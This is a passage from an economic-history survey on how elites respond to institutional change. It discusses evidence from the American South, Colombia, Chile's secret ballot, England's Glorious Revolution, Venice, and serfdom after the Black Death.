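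This supports the model's assumption that the same elite survives the change in the rules, but it doesn't show that the elite cancelled the change. A family can regain its rank by opening a textile mill, without any influence over labour law. The study also compares rich Southerners with other rich Southerners, and the region as a whole fell far behind the North.

The planters offset only part of their loss of slave labour. Ager and colleagues point out that planters never stopped freed people from moving in search of better terms, and had to pay them more than it had cost to keep them as slaves. Many planters settled for sharecropping, in which a family farmed its own plot and gave the owner part of the crop. Wiener considered this a major concession. Between 1860 and 1870, the share of land in farms of 500 acres or more fell from a third to 11 per cent in the five main cotton states. The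 system that replaced slavery was not slavery under another name, though it kept most Black workers poor for generations.

### Elections under an old elite

Colombia is closer to a captured democracy. Its Liberal and Conservative parties first competed in an election in 1850 and have taken turns in power for most of the time since. In 1986 a new left-wing party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in Congress and 23 mayoralties. Two years later, according to an Amnesty International report that Acemoglu and Robinson cite, more than 500 of its members had been murdered, including a former presidential candidate and four members of Congress, probably with help from people in the army and government. Colombia kept elections and universal suffrage, but voters lost one of the parties they could have chosen.

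In Liberia, the descendants of freed American slaves governed through a single party from 1877 to 1980, although they made up about 3 to 5 per cent of the population in the 1960s. The people of the interior gained political representation in 1944, but in the early 1960s about a quarter of the labour force was still doing forced labour on public works and rubber plantations.

Acemoglu and Robinson chose these cases to illustrate the model and say that the cases do not test it. Indonesia provides something closer to a test. When President Soeharto's dictatorship fell in 1998, the new government let the mayors he had left in place finish their terms. Because the terms had begun at different times, some districts waited much longer than others for a new mayor, for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

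Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2017), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, used these differences to study how an old elite survives a transition. Districts that kept their Soeharto-era mayors longer went on to have worse government, less political competition and more members of the old elite in power. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues explain this pattern with an adapted version of the 2008 model, and interpret it to mean that a slow transition lets the old elite capture the new democracy.

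The study is good evidence for a partial offset, because all these districts went through the same national change of regime and differed mainly in how long the old mayors stayed. It can't show a full offset, because it compares democratic districts with one another rather than with the dictatorship. It also suggests that timing matters in a way the basic model leaves out. Landowners in that model adjust their spending as soon as the regime changes, but the old elite in Indonesia did better when it had more time in office.

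### Chile's secret ballot

Chile gave the vote to all literate men in 1874. Some progressive Chileans opposed the change because they expected landlords to control how peasants voted. Landlords largely did so for the next eighty years. Many of their permanent workers, called inquilinos, lived on the estate and were better off than the casual labourers outside it. Landlords taught them to sign their names so that they would pass as literate, registered them, and went with them to the polls.

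Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, explain why landlords could control their workers' votes cheaply. A landlord can't watch his workers all the time, so he pays them somewhat more than they could earn elsewhere, and they work hard because they are afraid to lose the job. The same fear can make them vote as he wishes. He doesn't have to pay the full price of each vote, because he already pays the extra wages to make them work hard.

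However, a landlord can punish a worker for his vote only if he knows how the worker voted. Before 1958 landlords could easily find out, because each party printed its own ballot papers and voters had to ask for the one they wanted. During the debate over reform, a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that a secret ballot would leave them with two or three senators. In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party.

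In their 2006 working paper, Baland and Robinson compared parliamentary elections before and after the reform in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They expected right-wing parties, which traditionally represented the landowners, to lose the most support where inquilinos made up a large share of the voters. Between 1957 and 1965 the right's share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median, and by 16.2 points in those with fewer. In the rural province of Colchagua it fell from 70.2 to 22.5 per cent.

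The pattern is similar after accounting for permanent differences between municipalities. In 1957, when inquilinos' share of voters was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the right's share of the vote was about 6 points higher. By 1965 this link had disappeared, so the right had lost its extra advantage in the places where landlords had controlled the most votes. The results are weaker when Baland and Robinson allow each province to follow its own trend, partly because inquilinos were concentrated in certain provinces. The Christian Democrats were also winning over rural voters in these years, so the ballot may not explain the right's whole decline.

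This is the clearest case here of a formal reform that worked. The model may explain why it succeeded where the suffrage law of 1874 had not. Giving workers the vote adds to their power, but the elite can respond by buying or coercing more votes. A secret ballot makes that response much less effective, because a landlord can no longer check how workers voted. Baland and Robinson also point to the unusual position of the president, Carlos Ibáñez, who had won office in 1952 with a mixed coalition outside the traditional parties and probably hoped the reform would disrupt them.

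Bellemare's *Land and Politics* reports a later study which found that the reform lowered land prices by about 26 per cent in areas where inquilinos were common. Apparently, buyers had been paying for the votes that came with an estate and did not expect landowners to find an equally good way to turn land into votes. The ballot did not limit the power of the army, however, which staged a coup in 1973.

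## Atlantic trade, merchants and the Glorious Revolution

Landowners in Chile and the American South used old wealth to keep old rules. In early modern Europe, merchants who grew rich on ocean trade used new wealth to change them, at least in some countries. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, argue that this is how the English and the Dutch came to limit their monarchs, and why their economies then outgrew the rest of Europe. They apply their cycle of institutions and resources to a rising group:

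1. After about 1500, sea routes to the Americas, Africa and Asia brought large profits to merchants, slave traders and colonial planters.
2. Where the crown controlled this trade, it and its allies took most of the profits. Elsewhere, much of the money went to merchants outside the royal circle.
3. Those merchants wanted protection from arbitrary taxes and royal monopolies, and they paid for the fight against the crown.
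4. Once they had limited the crown, they could invest more safely, and the economy grew faster.

The second step depends on the rules already in place. Kings raised money by selling monopolies, but the English Parliament blocked many that the Tudors and Stuarts tried to create. By 1600, it was fairly easy to become a merchant in England. In Portugal, the spice trade belonged to the crown, the navy doubled as the merchant fleet, and importers had to sell all spices through a royal office in Lisbon. The Spanish crown ran colonial trade through the House of Trade in Seville, which it supervised closely.

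France falls in between. Its kings were about as absolute as Spain's, but early ocean trade enriched some French merchants, particularly Protestants. Louis XIII besieged their stronghold of La Rochelle, Louis XIV outlawed their church, and the crown then kept much of the overseas trade for itself.

The profits from Atlantic trade were small compared with the whole economy but large compared with the cost of fighting a king. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that Western Europe's trade with the rest of the world came to less than 4 per cent of its output before 1800. In the first half of the seventeenth century, the English made a profit of perhaps £200,000 a year from Atlantic trade, in 1600 prices, and a soldier cost about £20 a year. One year's profits could therefore have paid for 10,000 soldiers for a year, and the armies of the English Civil War usually numbered between 10,000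 and 20,000 men.

Kings were aware of the danger. When the Virginia Company was choosing a treasurer, James I told it, "Choose the devil if you will, but not Sir Edwin Sandys". Sandys was a leader of the parliamentary opposition.

The Dutch fought a foreign monarchy, the Habsburgs, who held the Netherlands in 1500 and later ruled it from Spain, taxing it heavily to pay for their wars. A series of uprisings began in 1572, and the war of independence lasted until 1648. Holland's contribution to the war rose from 960,000 guilders in 1579 to five million in 1599. In 1609 Philip III of Spain offered peace and independence if the Dutch would withdraw from the East and West Indies, but the government refused because too many leading merchants and officials had invested in the Dutch East India Company.

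The dates fit only part of the argument. The Dutch began to seek direct access to Asia and America in the 1590s, about twenty years after their revolt started, so profits from those voyages can't have caused the revolt. Those profits may have helped the Dutch win, along with older sources of wealth such as the Baltic trade.

### The evidence from countries and cities

Acemoglu and colleagues count Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain as Atlantic traders. They measure economic development by the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000, and political institutions by a score from 1, where nothing regularly limits the ruler, to 7, where bodies such as a parliament have at least as much power as the ruler. The averages in the table give more weight to more populous countries.

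| | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban share, Atlantic traders | 10.1% | 13.6% | 14.5% | 19.8% | 24.5% |
| Urban share, rest of Western Europe | 11.4% | 14.0% | 13.1% | 16.9% | 17% |
| Constraints on the ruler, Atlantic traders | 1.75 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 4.00 | – |
| Constraints on the ruler, rest of Western Europe | 1.99 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.90 | – |

The Atlantic traders started slightly behind the rest of Western Europe on both measures and ended well ahead. They were not growing unusually fast before 1500, so it is less likely that they would have pulled ahead anyway. About half the difference in urban growth remains when Britain is left out.

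A country that was already doing well might have been more likely to take up ocean trade, so Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis using the length of each country's Atlantic coast relative to its area, which no government could choose. The results are similar. On this measure, the Dutch coastline accounts for about 6.5 of the 12 percentage points by which urban growth in the Netherlands exceeded Italy's.

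In the regressions on institutions, the constraint score of Atlantic trading countries had risen by 2.1 points relative to other European countries by 1800, and by 3.0 points by 1850. Controlling for Protestantism, wars, a Roman past and distance from the equator makes little difference.

However, the gap in 1700 and 1750 was only about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Dutch independence and the English revolution both came before 1700, but most of the increase in the traders' average came later, in a century that ended with the French Revolution. France had far more people than the Netherlands and counts for much more in the average. With the coastline measure, the difference in institutions is clear from 1700, but so is the difference in urban growth. The data therefore can't establish that better institutions came first.

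The most distinctive prediction is that trade should have limited rulers only where their power was already limited. To test it, Acemoglu and colleagues combined the growth of Atlantic trade with each country's average score for constraints on rulers in 1400 and 1500. Their estimates imply that the growth of trade had practically no effect on later constraints in an Atlantic trader that began with the lowest score, 1, but raised the score by about 3.3 points between 1500 and 1800 in one that began at 3, as the Netherlands did. Without weighting countries by population, the advantage of starting at 3 rather than 1 shrinks to about 1.9 points.

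The theory predicts this result, but the result depends on differences among five countries. Acemoglu and colleagues also coded most of the scores themselves from a historical encyclopaedia, so hindsight may have influenced them. They note that recent historians consider Spanish kings less absolute than older accounts did, especially outside Castile.

Daudin challenged the economic half of the argument in *The Rise of Europe and Atlantic Trade* (2010), a preliminary study of 193 European cities. He confirmed that cities did better in countries with both Atlantic trade and good starting institutions. But he also found that, within a country, towns near an Atlantic port grew faster than those further away. National institutions can't explain this difference, because a law limiting the king applies equally in a port and an inland town. The advantage of being near a port also did not depend on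 good institutions, and it may have been larger where they were bad.

Daudin then divided Europe into squares 75 kilometres wide, which let him include 684 cities, and found the same pattern. His estimates suggest that being near Atlantic ports mattered about three times as much for urban growth as starting institutions did, though he measured the effect of institutions imprecisely. Trade could have helped nearby towns in many ways, for example by giving people new goods to work for. This weakens economic growth as evidence that merchants limited the crown, though it doesn't contradict the claim itself.

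### Shareholders in the Long Parliament

Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he called it to raise money for a war against the Scots. In 1642 he sent troops into the House of Commons to arrest five of his leading opponents, all of whom owned shares in overseas companies. The attempted arrests helped to start the Civil War.

Jha (2015), in *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes*, tested whether owning overseas shares influenced which side politicians took. He collected information on 528 members of the Long Parliament, which first met in 1640, including their family wealth, fathers' occupations, court ties and constituencies. Between 16 and 24 per cent of them owned overseas shares, depending on how strictly he matched names in company records. Shareholders were 11 to 23 percentage points more likely to rebel than otherwise similar members, depending on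 the controls and on whether he added surviving members of the 1628 Parliament.

Jha also found that shareholders were over 20 percentage points more likely to lend money for the defence of London in 1642. In the House of Lords, 48 per cent of investors rebelled, against 30 per cent of other peers. Owning shares in domestic companies made no clear difference, so the pattern probably isn't due to a general willingness to take risks.

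Men who already disliked the king may have been more inclined to buy overseas shares. To account for this, Jha used the fact that members who had turned 21 in a year when a company first sold shares were more likely to become investors, particularly if their fathers lived near London. This gives much larger estimates, around 60 points. But a member's age predicts share ownership only weakly, so these estimates are better evidence that there was an effect than of its size.

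These investors do not look much like merchants outside the royal circle. Most of the members whom shares probably tipped towards rebellion were the sons of gentlemen, and shareholders were, if anything, more likely than other members to have held royal office. Many merchants with royal monopolies also turned against Charles I. Landed gentlemen who invested in colonies had reasons to care about the king's foreign policy and taxes that other landowners did not. This may have made it easier for landowners and merchants to act together, so the shares may have mattered as much for solving the collective action problem as for the wealth they brought.

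### What changed in 1689

Parliament won the Civil War and executed Charles I in 1649, but after its general, Oliver Cromwell, died, it brought back the monarchy in 1660. Charles II stopped paying many of his debts in 1672 and called no parliaments in his last years. His brother James II, a Catholic who became king in 1685, expanded the army, promoted Catholic officers and tried to fill Parliament with his supporters.

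James also understood that trade was changing the balance of power. *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, by Pincus and Robinson, cites a memorandum that circulated at his court in 1685, which argued that trade had become the larger part of the nation's wealth and so "must influence the power for good or ill". Harrington had made the same argument about land. James planned to draw revenue from an overseas empire in America and India with little oversight from Parliament. If he had succeeded, the same trade that enriched his opponents would have made him more independent of them, much as trade did for the king of Portugal.

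In 1688 politicians from both main parties, the Whigs and the Tories, invited William of Orange to intervene. William was the military leader of the Dutch Republic and the husband of James's Protestant daughter Mary. He landed with a Dutch army in November, some of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France. Parliament made William and Mary joint monarchs in February 1689. The East India Company, which owed its monopoly to the crown, had supported James, but most merchants backed William and gave him perhaps £800,000.

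In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution imposed new rules that made the crown's promises to repay loans and respect property credible. In their account, the settlement of 1689 gave Parliament a permanent role and the right to audit the king's spending, made his special powers subject to the common law, and protected judges from dismissal. The rules held because a king who broke them could expect to lose his throne.

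Pincus and Robinson agree that 1688 was a turning point, but they found almost none of these new rules. The Declaration of Rights stated only that parliaments ought to meet frequently, whereas a fourteenth-century statute of Edward III had already required one every year. Parliament had claimed powers to oversee royal spending in 1624, 1644 and 1667, and it had abolished the king's special courts in 1641. The threat of removal wasn't new either, since Charles I had been executed. The main new rule excluded Catholics from the throne, and it seems to have had little long-term effect on politics or the economy.

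They argue that Parliament became better able to enforce the old rules. From 1689 it met every year, in sessions that lasted almost twice as long as before and passed more than twice as many laws. William wanted the customs revenue for life, as earlier monarchs had usually received it, but Parliament granted it for only four years. A court ruled that the king could not create overseas trading monopolies on his own authority, and William let the ruling stand. Parliament had failed to push Charles II into a war with France in 1678, but in 1689 it got William to declare war sooner than he wanted.

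The law on annual parliaments is good evidence that rules need power behind them. It was law for three centuries while kings called parliaments when it suited them. Parliament began to meet every year only when its bargaining position had improved, and no new law required this.

The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. One common explanation is that William needed money for his war with France. The war cost almost £5.5 million a year, about three quarters of the state's budget, and only Parliament could raise that much. Pincus and Robinson object that English kings had fought wars for centuries without losing power, and that Louis XIV fought these same wars and remained an absolute monarch. William also gave up a tax on hearths that had brought James £200,000 a year, so some of his dependence on Parliament was his own doing.

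Pincus and Robinson put more weight on party politics. The Tories wanted a cheap war at sea, a small state and an overseas empire based on land. The Whigs, who had strong support among merchants and manufacturers, were willing to pay for a large army in Europe, so William needed them. The Whigs created the Bank of England in 1694 and dominated policy for decades. In this account, commercial wealth gave Parliament more power mainly because it strengthened a party that wanted an expensive state under its own control.

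The argument risks circularity, because Parliament's success is also part of the evidence that it had become stronger. Pincus and Robinson partly avoid this by quoting people who described the shift in wealth before the revolution. But Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, finds no strong shift of power towards the commercial classes between 1650 and 1760, since the share of national income going to people in industry and commerce rose only slightly between 1688 and 1759. An earlier shift remains possible, and it would matter most for the revolution itself. The economic historian Quinn attributes the settlement more to William's weak bargaining position than to Parliament's strength. Removing James also took a foreign army, so English merchants' wealth was at most one of several sources of de facto power.

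It is also unclear why later kings respected the new arrangement. A written declaration can help scattered opponents agree on which royal act should trigger resistance, but this one did not define such an act, and it gave Parliament no way to assemble if the king refused to call it. William vetoed bills and suspended a session without provoking a revolt. Pincus and Robinson conclude that the question needs much more research.

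### Interest rates and property

If the revolution had made property safer, lenders should have accepted lower interest rates. Gregory Clark tested this in 1996 using returns on English land and property rents, and found no effect of 1688. He concluded that private property had been secure since at least 1600. Quinn found that one London banker's interest rates even rose after the revolution.

The government's credit improved, but only after the war of 1688–97. Quinn reports that during the war lenders charged the government about 4 percentage points more than they charged private borrowers, but between 1698 and 1705 they charged it slightly less. Lenders may have been waiting to see whether William and the new constitution would survive the war.

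Pincus and Robinson consider interest rates the wrong test. Lenders trusted the Stuart kings so little that they limited how much they would lend them, whatever the interest rate. Greater trust should therefore have led to larger loans, and government debt did grow enormously after 1688. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the state's promises became more credible, but not of the claim that private property became more secure. Pincus and Robinson accept that the revolution did little to protect property, although they add that James might have endangered it if he had stayed in power.

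Hodgson argues that wealthy people's property had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century, and that the obstacle to growth was the kind of rights they held. Inheritance settlements prevented many families from selling or mortgaging their land to raise money for trade or industry. He attributes the later change mainly to the wars that followed 1688, which forced the state to build a modern system of taxes and credit. This gave landowners more opportunities to borrow against their land, though he presents the link as a hypothesis because few figures on such lending survive.

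This evidence weakens the last step in Acemoglu and colleagues' argument more than the earlier ones. Merchants and their allies may well have limited the crown even if the limits did not make ordinary property much safer. Merchants had more specific complaints, such as royal monopolies and arbitrary taxes on trade.

### Who gained access to power

Those complaints got a better hearing after 1688. Petitions to the House of Commons increased sharply, and many attacked monopolies. One target was the Royal African Company, which held the English monopoly on the slave trade. The petitioners wanted to buy and sell slaves themselves, and the trade grew after they were allowed to. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the new institutions as oligarchic because they gave power to wealthy merchants and landowners and did not protect everyone's rights.

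Landed families also found Parliament more useful after the revolution. They could ask it for a private act to change an inheritance settlement, for instance so they could sell land. Parliament approved about half of these estate bills between the Restoration and the revolution, and almost four fifths from then until 1702. Gentry families, who ranked below the titled aristocracy, brought about eight more bills per session than before, while the number from aristocratic families did not change. More people could therefore use Parliament, though all of them still owned land.

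In *Political Representation in the Era of Britain's Expanding Overseas Trade*, Fresh (2019) collected biographies of members of the House of Commons from 1550 to 1750 and found that more members had commercial interests as trade grew, especially in the places that trade affected most. The increase came from the new trades with Asia and the Americas, not from the older trade with continental Europe. This fits the claim that new wealth buys political power.

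But the new commercial members came largely from the old elite. Fresh found that political families held a growing share of the seats over the period, as did members with aristocratic connections. Places with more trade did not bring in more newcomers, and the revolution of 1688 did not change this pattern. Her explanation is that English trade consisted mostly of imports, and a merchant needed a lot of capital to buy goods abroad, ship them and store them until he could sell them. Families that were already rich were best placed to do this, so they moved into trade and kept their seats.

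### Venice

Venice's merchants went further and eventually closed politics to newcomers by law. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) traces the process. The city's ruler, the doge, had been close to a hereditary monarch. As trade with the eastern Mediterranean enriched a broad group of merchants, they ended hereditary succession in 1032 and set up a parliament, the Great Council, in 1172. These steps match what happened in England and the Netherlands, but they came several centuries earlier and without Atlantic trade.

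A contract called the colleganza helped keep the merchant class open to newcomers. An investor who stayed in Venice put up the money for a voyage, and a merchant who travelled with the goods received part of the profit, typically a quarter. If the voyage failed, the travelling merchant did not have to repay the loss. A young man with no capital could therefore make a fortune in a few voyages, and some who did later won seats in the Great Council.

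Established families then had to share profits and offices with people who had recently been poor. From 1297 a group of especially wealthy merchants pushed through a series of laws, known as the Serrata (closure), that made council membership hereditary. The council grew at first, because the laws let in many families that already had some claim to a seat, but it became very hard for anyone else to join. In the following decades the same elite also restricted the most profitable long-distance trade, which state-owned galleys carried, to nobles.

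Puga and Trefler compiled the names of 8,178 members of the council and checked which families used the colleganza before and after 1297. They also used records of 6,959 marriages between 1400 and 1599 to show how leading families formed alliances to control the galley trade. The families that were already powerful before the closure gained the most from it. These families kept the limits on the doge, which protected them, and removed the openness that had allowed some of their ancestors to rise.

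## Labour scarcity after the Black Death and the two fates of serfdom

English and Venetian merchants gained de facto power by growing rich, but peasants could gain it while owning almost nothing, because landowners depended on their work. The Black Death, a plague epidemic, reached Sicily in October 1347. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed 30 to 50 per cent of the population of Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. The plague left fields, animals and buildings intact, so landowners had as much land as before but far fewer people to farm it.

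In western Europe, the survivors eventually got better terms, and serfdom had declined across most of the region by 1500. In Bohemia, Poland and Russia, serfdom became stricter over the following centuries, and in some places it lasted into the 1860s. Historians call this eastern revival the second serfdom.

A serf held land from a lord and, as part of the rent, worked the lord's own fields, often several days a week. He needed the lord's permission to move away, and the lord usually judged his disputes and punished his offences. Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, notes that eastern Europe had few serfs in 1300. Lords there had needed settlers from the west and attracted them by letting them sell their land and move freely. Labour scarcity had once made these peasants freer, so it is odd that it later seemed to make them less free.

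### Domar and Brenner

Domar (1969), published in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery*, explained how a scarcity of workers could lead to peasants losing their freedom. Where anyone can farm good land for free, a landowner can't hire a man for less than the man could grow on his own farm. The man grows no more than that as an employee, so the landowner earns nothing. If the government gives all the land to landowners, they still compete for scarce workers until they are paying out nearly the whole harvest in wages. They can live off other people's work only if the government also forbids peasants to leave. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

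He took the idea from Russian history. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The tsars fought long wars in this period, and because taxes did not cover the cost of their soldiers, the tsars gave the soldiers estates to live on. But the conquest of the Volga valley, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country to farm it. Soldiers with land and nobody to work it pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. The magnates had favoured free movement because they could lure peasants from smaller estates with privileges and protection, but by then they had lost much of their power.

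The argument also works in reverse. When a population grows until workers will accept little more than they need to survive, a free labourer costs hardly more than a serf, and a landowner can live on rent without forcing anyone to stay. Domar thought this fitted western Europe in 1300, when the countryside was crowded and serfdom was in decline. He admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" for the period after 1348, when land became plentiful again and serfdom did not return. He also could not explain why a government would side with landowners. Without that support, free land leads to free farmers, as it did in the American North.

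The medieval historian Michael Postan argued that labour scarcity ended serfdom because lords who were short of tenants competed for them by cutting rents and labour dues and giving up control over their movements. Brenner (1976), in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-industrial Europe*, objected that similar changes in population had led to opposite results in different parts of Europe. Supply and demand can explain a rent that two people agree on, but many lords could raise a tenant's fees at will or stop him from leaving. Brenner argued that conflicts between lords and peasants determined whether lords had this power, and therefore who gained from scarcity.

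His objection assumes that East and West suffered much the same shock, which is hard to establish. Peters considers death rates similar across Europe, but her figures include none from Poland, Bohemia or Russia. Jedwab and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate mortality for eastern Europe as a whole, and their evidence from its cities suggests that it was relatively low. The Black Death can also hardly be the only cause of the divergence, because the two halves of Europe grew apart slowly. Governments passed 84 of the 92 laws on serfdom that Peters counts between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, at least 150 years after the plague arrived, although later epidemics and wars kept labour scarce for much of that time.

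### A model of labour coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how Domar and Postan could both be right. When workers become scarce, what each one produces becomes more valuable, which gives a lord more reason to use force. But a worker's outside option (what he can get by leaving) may also improve, which gives the lord less reason to use force. Whether coercion increases depends on which effect is stronger.

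Suppose, as a simplification, that the lord keeps whatever a worker produces beyond his outside option. With invented numbers:

| | Value of the worker's output | Outside option | Lord's gain from holding him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| After it, with few towns | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| After it, with many towns | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Workers get most of the benefit of labour scarcity where many towns compete to hire them. Where there are few towns, a runaway has nowhere much better to go, and his lord has more to gain from holding him than before the plague.

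In the full model, the lord first decides how much to spend on force, such as guards, weapons or influence over the local court. A worker who refuses the lord's terms suffers a punishment of g before getting away, so refusing is worth the worker's outside option minus g. Each extra unit of g lets the lord cut the wage by one unit, but he pays that wage only when the work succeeds. An extra unit therefore saves him 0.5 on average if the work succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if it succeeds nine times in ten. Because hard work makes success more likely, a lord who wants it will use more force, up to the point where another unit costs as much as it saves.

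In the model, a lord uses less force on a worker who has somewhere better to go. A good outside option makes the worker more expensive to keep, so the lord settles for less effort from him, and force then saves the lord less. Serfs therefore have good reason to learn skills they could use elsewhere, and little reason to make themselves more useful to their lord. Force also harms the worker more than it benefits the lord, but a serf who owns nothing can't pay his lord to give it up.

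A runaway may also fall into the hands of another coercive lord. If γ is the probability that this happens and G is the usual level of force, then:

outside option = free wage − γG / (1 − γ)

If the free wage is 11 and G is 2, a serf's outside option is worth 10.5 when one runaway in five ends up with another lord who uses force, but only 3 when four in five do. High wages in a distant town are worth little to a serf who is unlikely to get there, and each lord who uses force makes it easier for other lords to hold their serfs.

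Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western peasants could go to the towns after the Black Death, while eastern towns were few and weak. They add that western Europe's demand for eastern grain made eastern labour more valuable. This second point is doubtful for the first century and a half after the plague, because a smaller population eats less. Peters reports that wheat in England cost about half as much in 1440–90 as before the plague, and that the price of rye at Königsberg in Prussia fell by 53 per cent between 1399 and 1508. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, cheaper grain gives landlords less reason to use force. Peters argues instead that nobles demanded serfdom because low grain prices and high wages were ruining them.

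### The English wage laws

The English government tried to hold wages down by law. In June 1349, while the plague was still spreading, Edward III issued the Ordinance of Labourers. It required able-bodied people under sixty to work for anyone who needed them, at the wages of 1346, unless they had land or a trade to live on. It also gave lords first claim on the labour of their own villeins (serfs). In 1351 Parliament complained that workers were ignoring the ordinance and demanding two or three times their old pay. Parliament's Statute of Labourers fixed wages for each job, such as 3 pence a day for a master carpenter and a penny a day for a haymaker. Royal justices fined large numbers of people for taking more.

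Workers evaded the laws by hiring themselves out by the day instead of the year, so that they could leave for a better offer. Employers often helped them, because a landowner with corn standing in the field would rather break the law than lose the harvest. Some added grain or meals to the legal wage, and others paid more than the law allowed. Henry Knighton, a chronicler at Leicester, complained that anyone who wanted workers had to give them what they asked. The landowners had a collective action problem of their own, because they would all have gained from low wages but each did better by outbidding his neighbours.

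The laws may have slowed the rise in wages for a while, and food stayed expensive until the 1370s. But by the middle of the fifteenth century, a labourer's wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague.

In June 1381, after the third poll tax in four years, rebels from Essex and Kent entered London. They wanted an end to villeinage, and many had burned the manor records that listed their obligations. Richard II, who was fourteen, met them at Mile End, promised them their freedom and had clerks write charters confirming it. He cancelled the charters within three weeks, after the rebels' leader Wat Tyler was dead and most of his followers had gone home. Parliament approved the cancellation that autumn. The episode is a simple example of the commitment problem in the franchise model.

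Villeinage died out anyway, though Parliament never passed an act abolishing it. Villeins left for manors where the lord had empty holdings and asked few questions, and lords who wanted to keep their tenants let them pay rent in money instead of labour. Villein land gradually became copyhold, which a tenant held by a copy of the entry in the manor's records and could eventually defend in the royal courts. Few villeins remained by 1500, though Elizabeth I was still selling some of them their freedom in the 1570s.

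Domar thought English landowners failed to restore serfdom because their interests conflicted. The plague hit some estates harder than others, and the landowners who had lost the most tenants wanted peasants to be free to move, at least for a time, so that they could attract new ones. He also considered whether landowners had needed fewer workers because they had switched to sheep, but found that exports of English wool, including wool in cloth, fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400.

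### Villages in Bohemia

Countries differ in laws and politics as well as labour scarcity, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scarcity. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, therefore compared villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. They used a 1757 tax register that recorded how much labour each village owed its lord. Officials had checked the lords' reports by visiting every village. Klein and Ogilvie excluded 321 villages with no information on labour dues, and 84 per cent of the remaining 11,349 owed labour.

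Villages with more land per worker owed more labour, as Domar would have expected. Klein and Ogilvie describe the effect as "not huge, but nor was it trivial". It was considerably larger when they included the work of the draft animals that serfs had to bring, and weaker where labour was very scarce. They also found evidence that Bohemia's towns were too weak to give serfs much of an outside option.

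Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) kept the main result in a revised version under the same title, but no longer based their analysis on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. A proper test of the model would have to compare countries and measure its two effects separately, but the records needed for that do not survive.

The Bohemian comparison depends on the assumption that labour dues did not themselves change how many people lived in a village. Klein and colleagues defend it by describing how hard it was to leave. A serf needed his lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and he might have to pay a fee or find a replacement. But some serfs fled anyway, and if they fled mainly from the harshest lords, coercion would have raised the amount of land per worker in some villages rather than resulting from it. Because every village was under the same laws, the study also can't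 explain why Bohemia had serfdom at all.

### Three plagues in Estonia

Plague deaths come closer to an experiment, because they probably had little to do with how a lord treated his serfs. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) studied three later plagues in Estonia, the last of which killed about 57 per cent of the population in 1710–12. A small German-speaking nobility owned most of the land under both Swedish and Russian rule. Written contracts set out how much labour each serf household owed, and officials updated them about every fifteen years. Raster collected thousands of these contracts and compared manors that had lost many people with manors in the same parish that had lost few. Deaths varied widely even between neighbouring manors, and within each county he found hardly any link between deaths in the last plague and earlier labour dues, soil or distance from roads.

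He measured coercion by the days of labour that serfs owed each week per Haken, a unit of about six hectares of suitable land. The average in 1732 was 27.5 days, so a household with a quarter of a Haken owed about seven days a week and had to send somebody to the lord's fields every day.

| Plague | Year of contracts | Manors | Average days per Haken | Extra days where the population loss was one standard deviation larger |
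|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1601–06 | 1638 | 99 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| 1657 | 1688 | 240 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| 1710–12 | 1732 | 460 | 27.5 | 2.2 |

Manors that lost more people demanded more labour after each of the three plagues, though the first two effects are small. For the last plague, Raster used direct records of deaths to isolate the population loss that the plague caused. This raises the estimated effect to about 5 days, a fifth of the average, but the range of error extends from almost zero to about 10 days. For the earlier plagues, he had to infer deaths from changes in population, but the population may also have fallen because serfs ran away from harsh lords. Labour per Haken is also an imperfect measure, because it rises if a household owes the same number of days but farms less land.

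Raster also found that scarcity raised dues more where serfs had fewer outside options and where lords faced less competition for workers. This finding is the best support here for Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation, because it compares places under the same nobility.

Average dues more than tripled between 1638 and 1688, the largest change in the table. The plagues don't explain this increase, which is far greater than the gap between badly hit and lightly hit manors after any of them. The three samples contain different manors, so the comparison over time is rough, but something other than local scarcity seems to have let lords across the country demand more.

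### Rulers, nobles and the right to leave

Eastern lords, like English employers, competed with one another for labour. Peters argues that agreements among the lords to restrict peasants would have collapsed, since each lord had empty land and could gain by offering a neighbour's peasants slightly better terms. They needed a law like Alabama's Black Code to stop this competition. In 1444 an official at Dirschau in Prussia reported that the local knights wanted a rule forbidding any lord to accept a peasant who did not carry a letter from his previous lord.

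Rulers had good reasons to refuse, because serfdom handed courts and policing to the nobles and weakened the state. Peters argues that rulers gave in where they depended on the nobility to pay for their wars, and were less likely to give in where they could raise money from other sources, such as towns, foreign lenders or colonies. Her data from the fourteenth to the eighteenth century support this pattern, and Russia's soldier-landowners fit it well. According to Domar, when leaders of the gentry's militia negotiated in 1610 and 1611 to put a Polish prince on the throne in Moscow, they demanded that the treaty forbid peasants to move.

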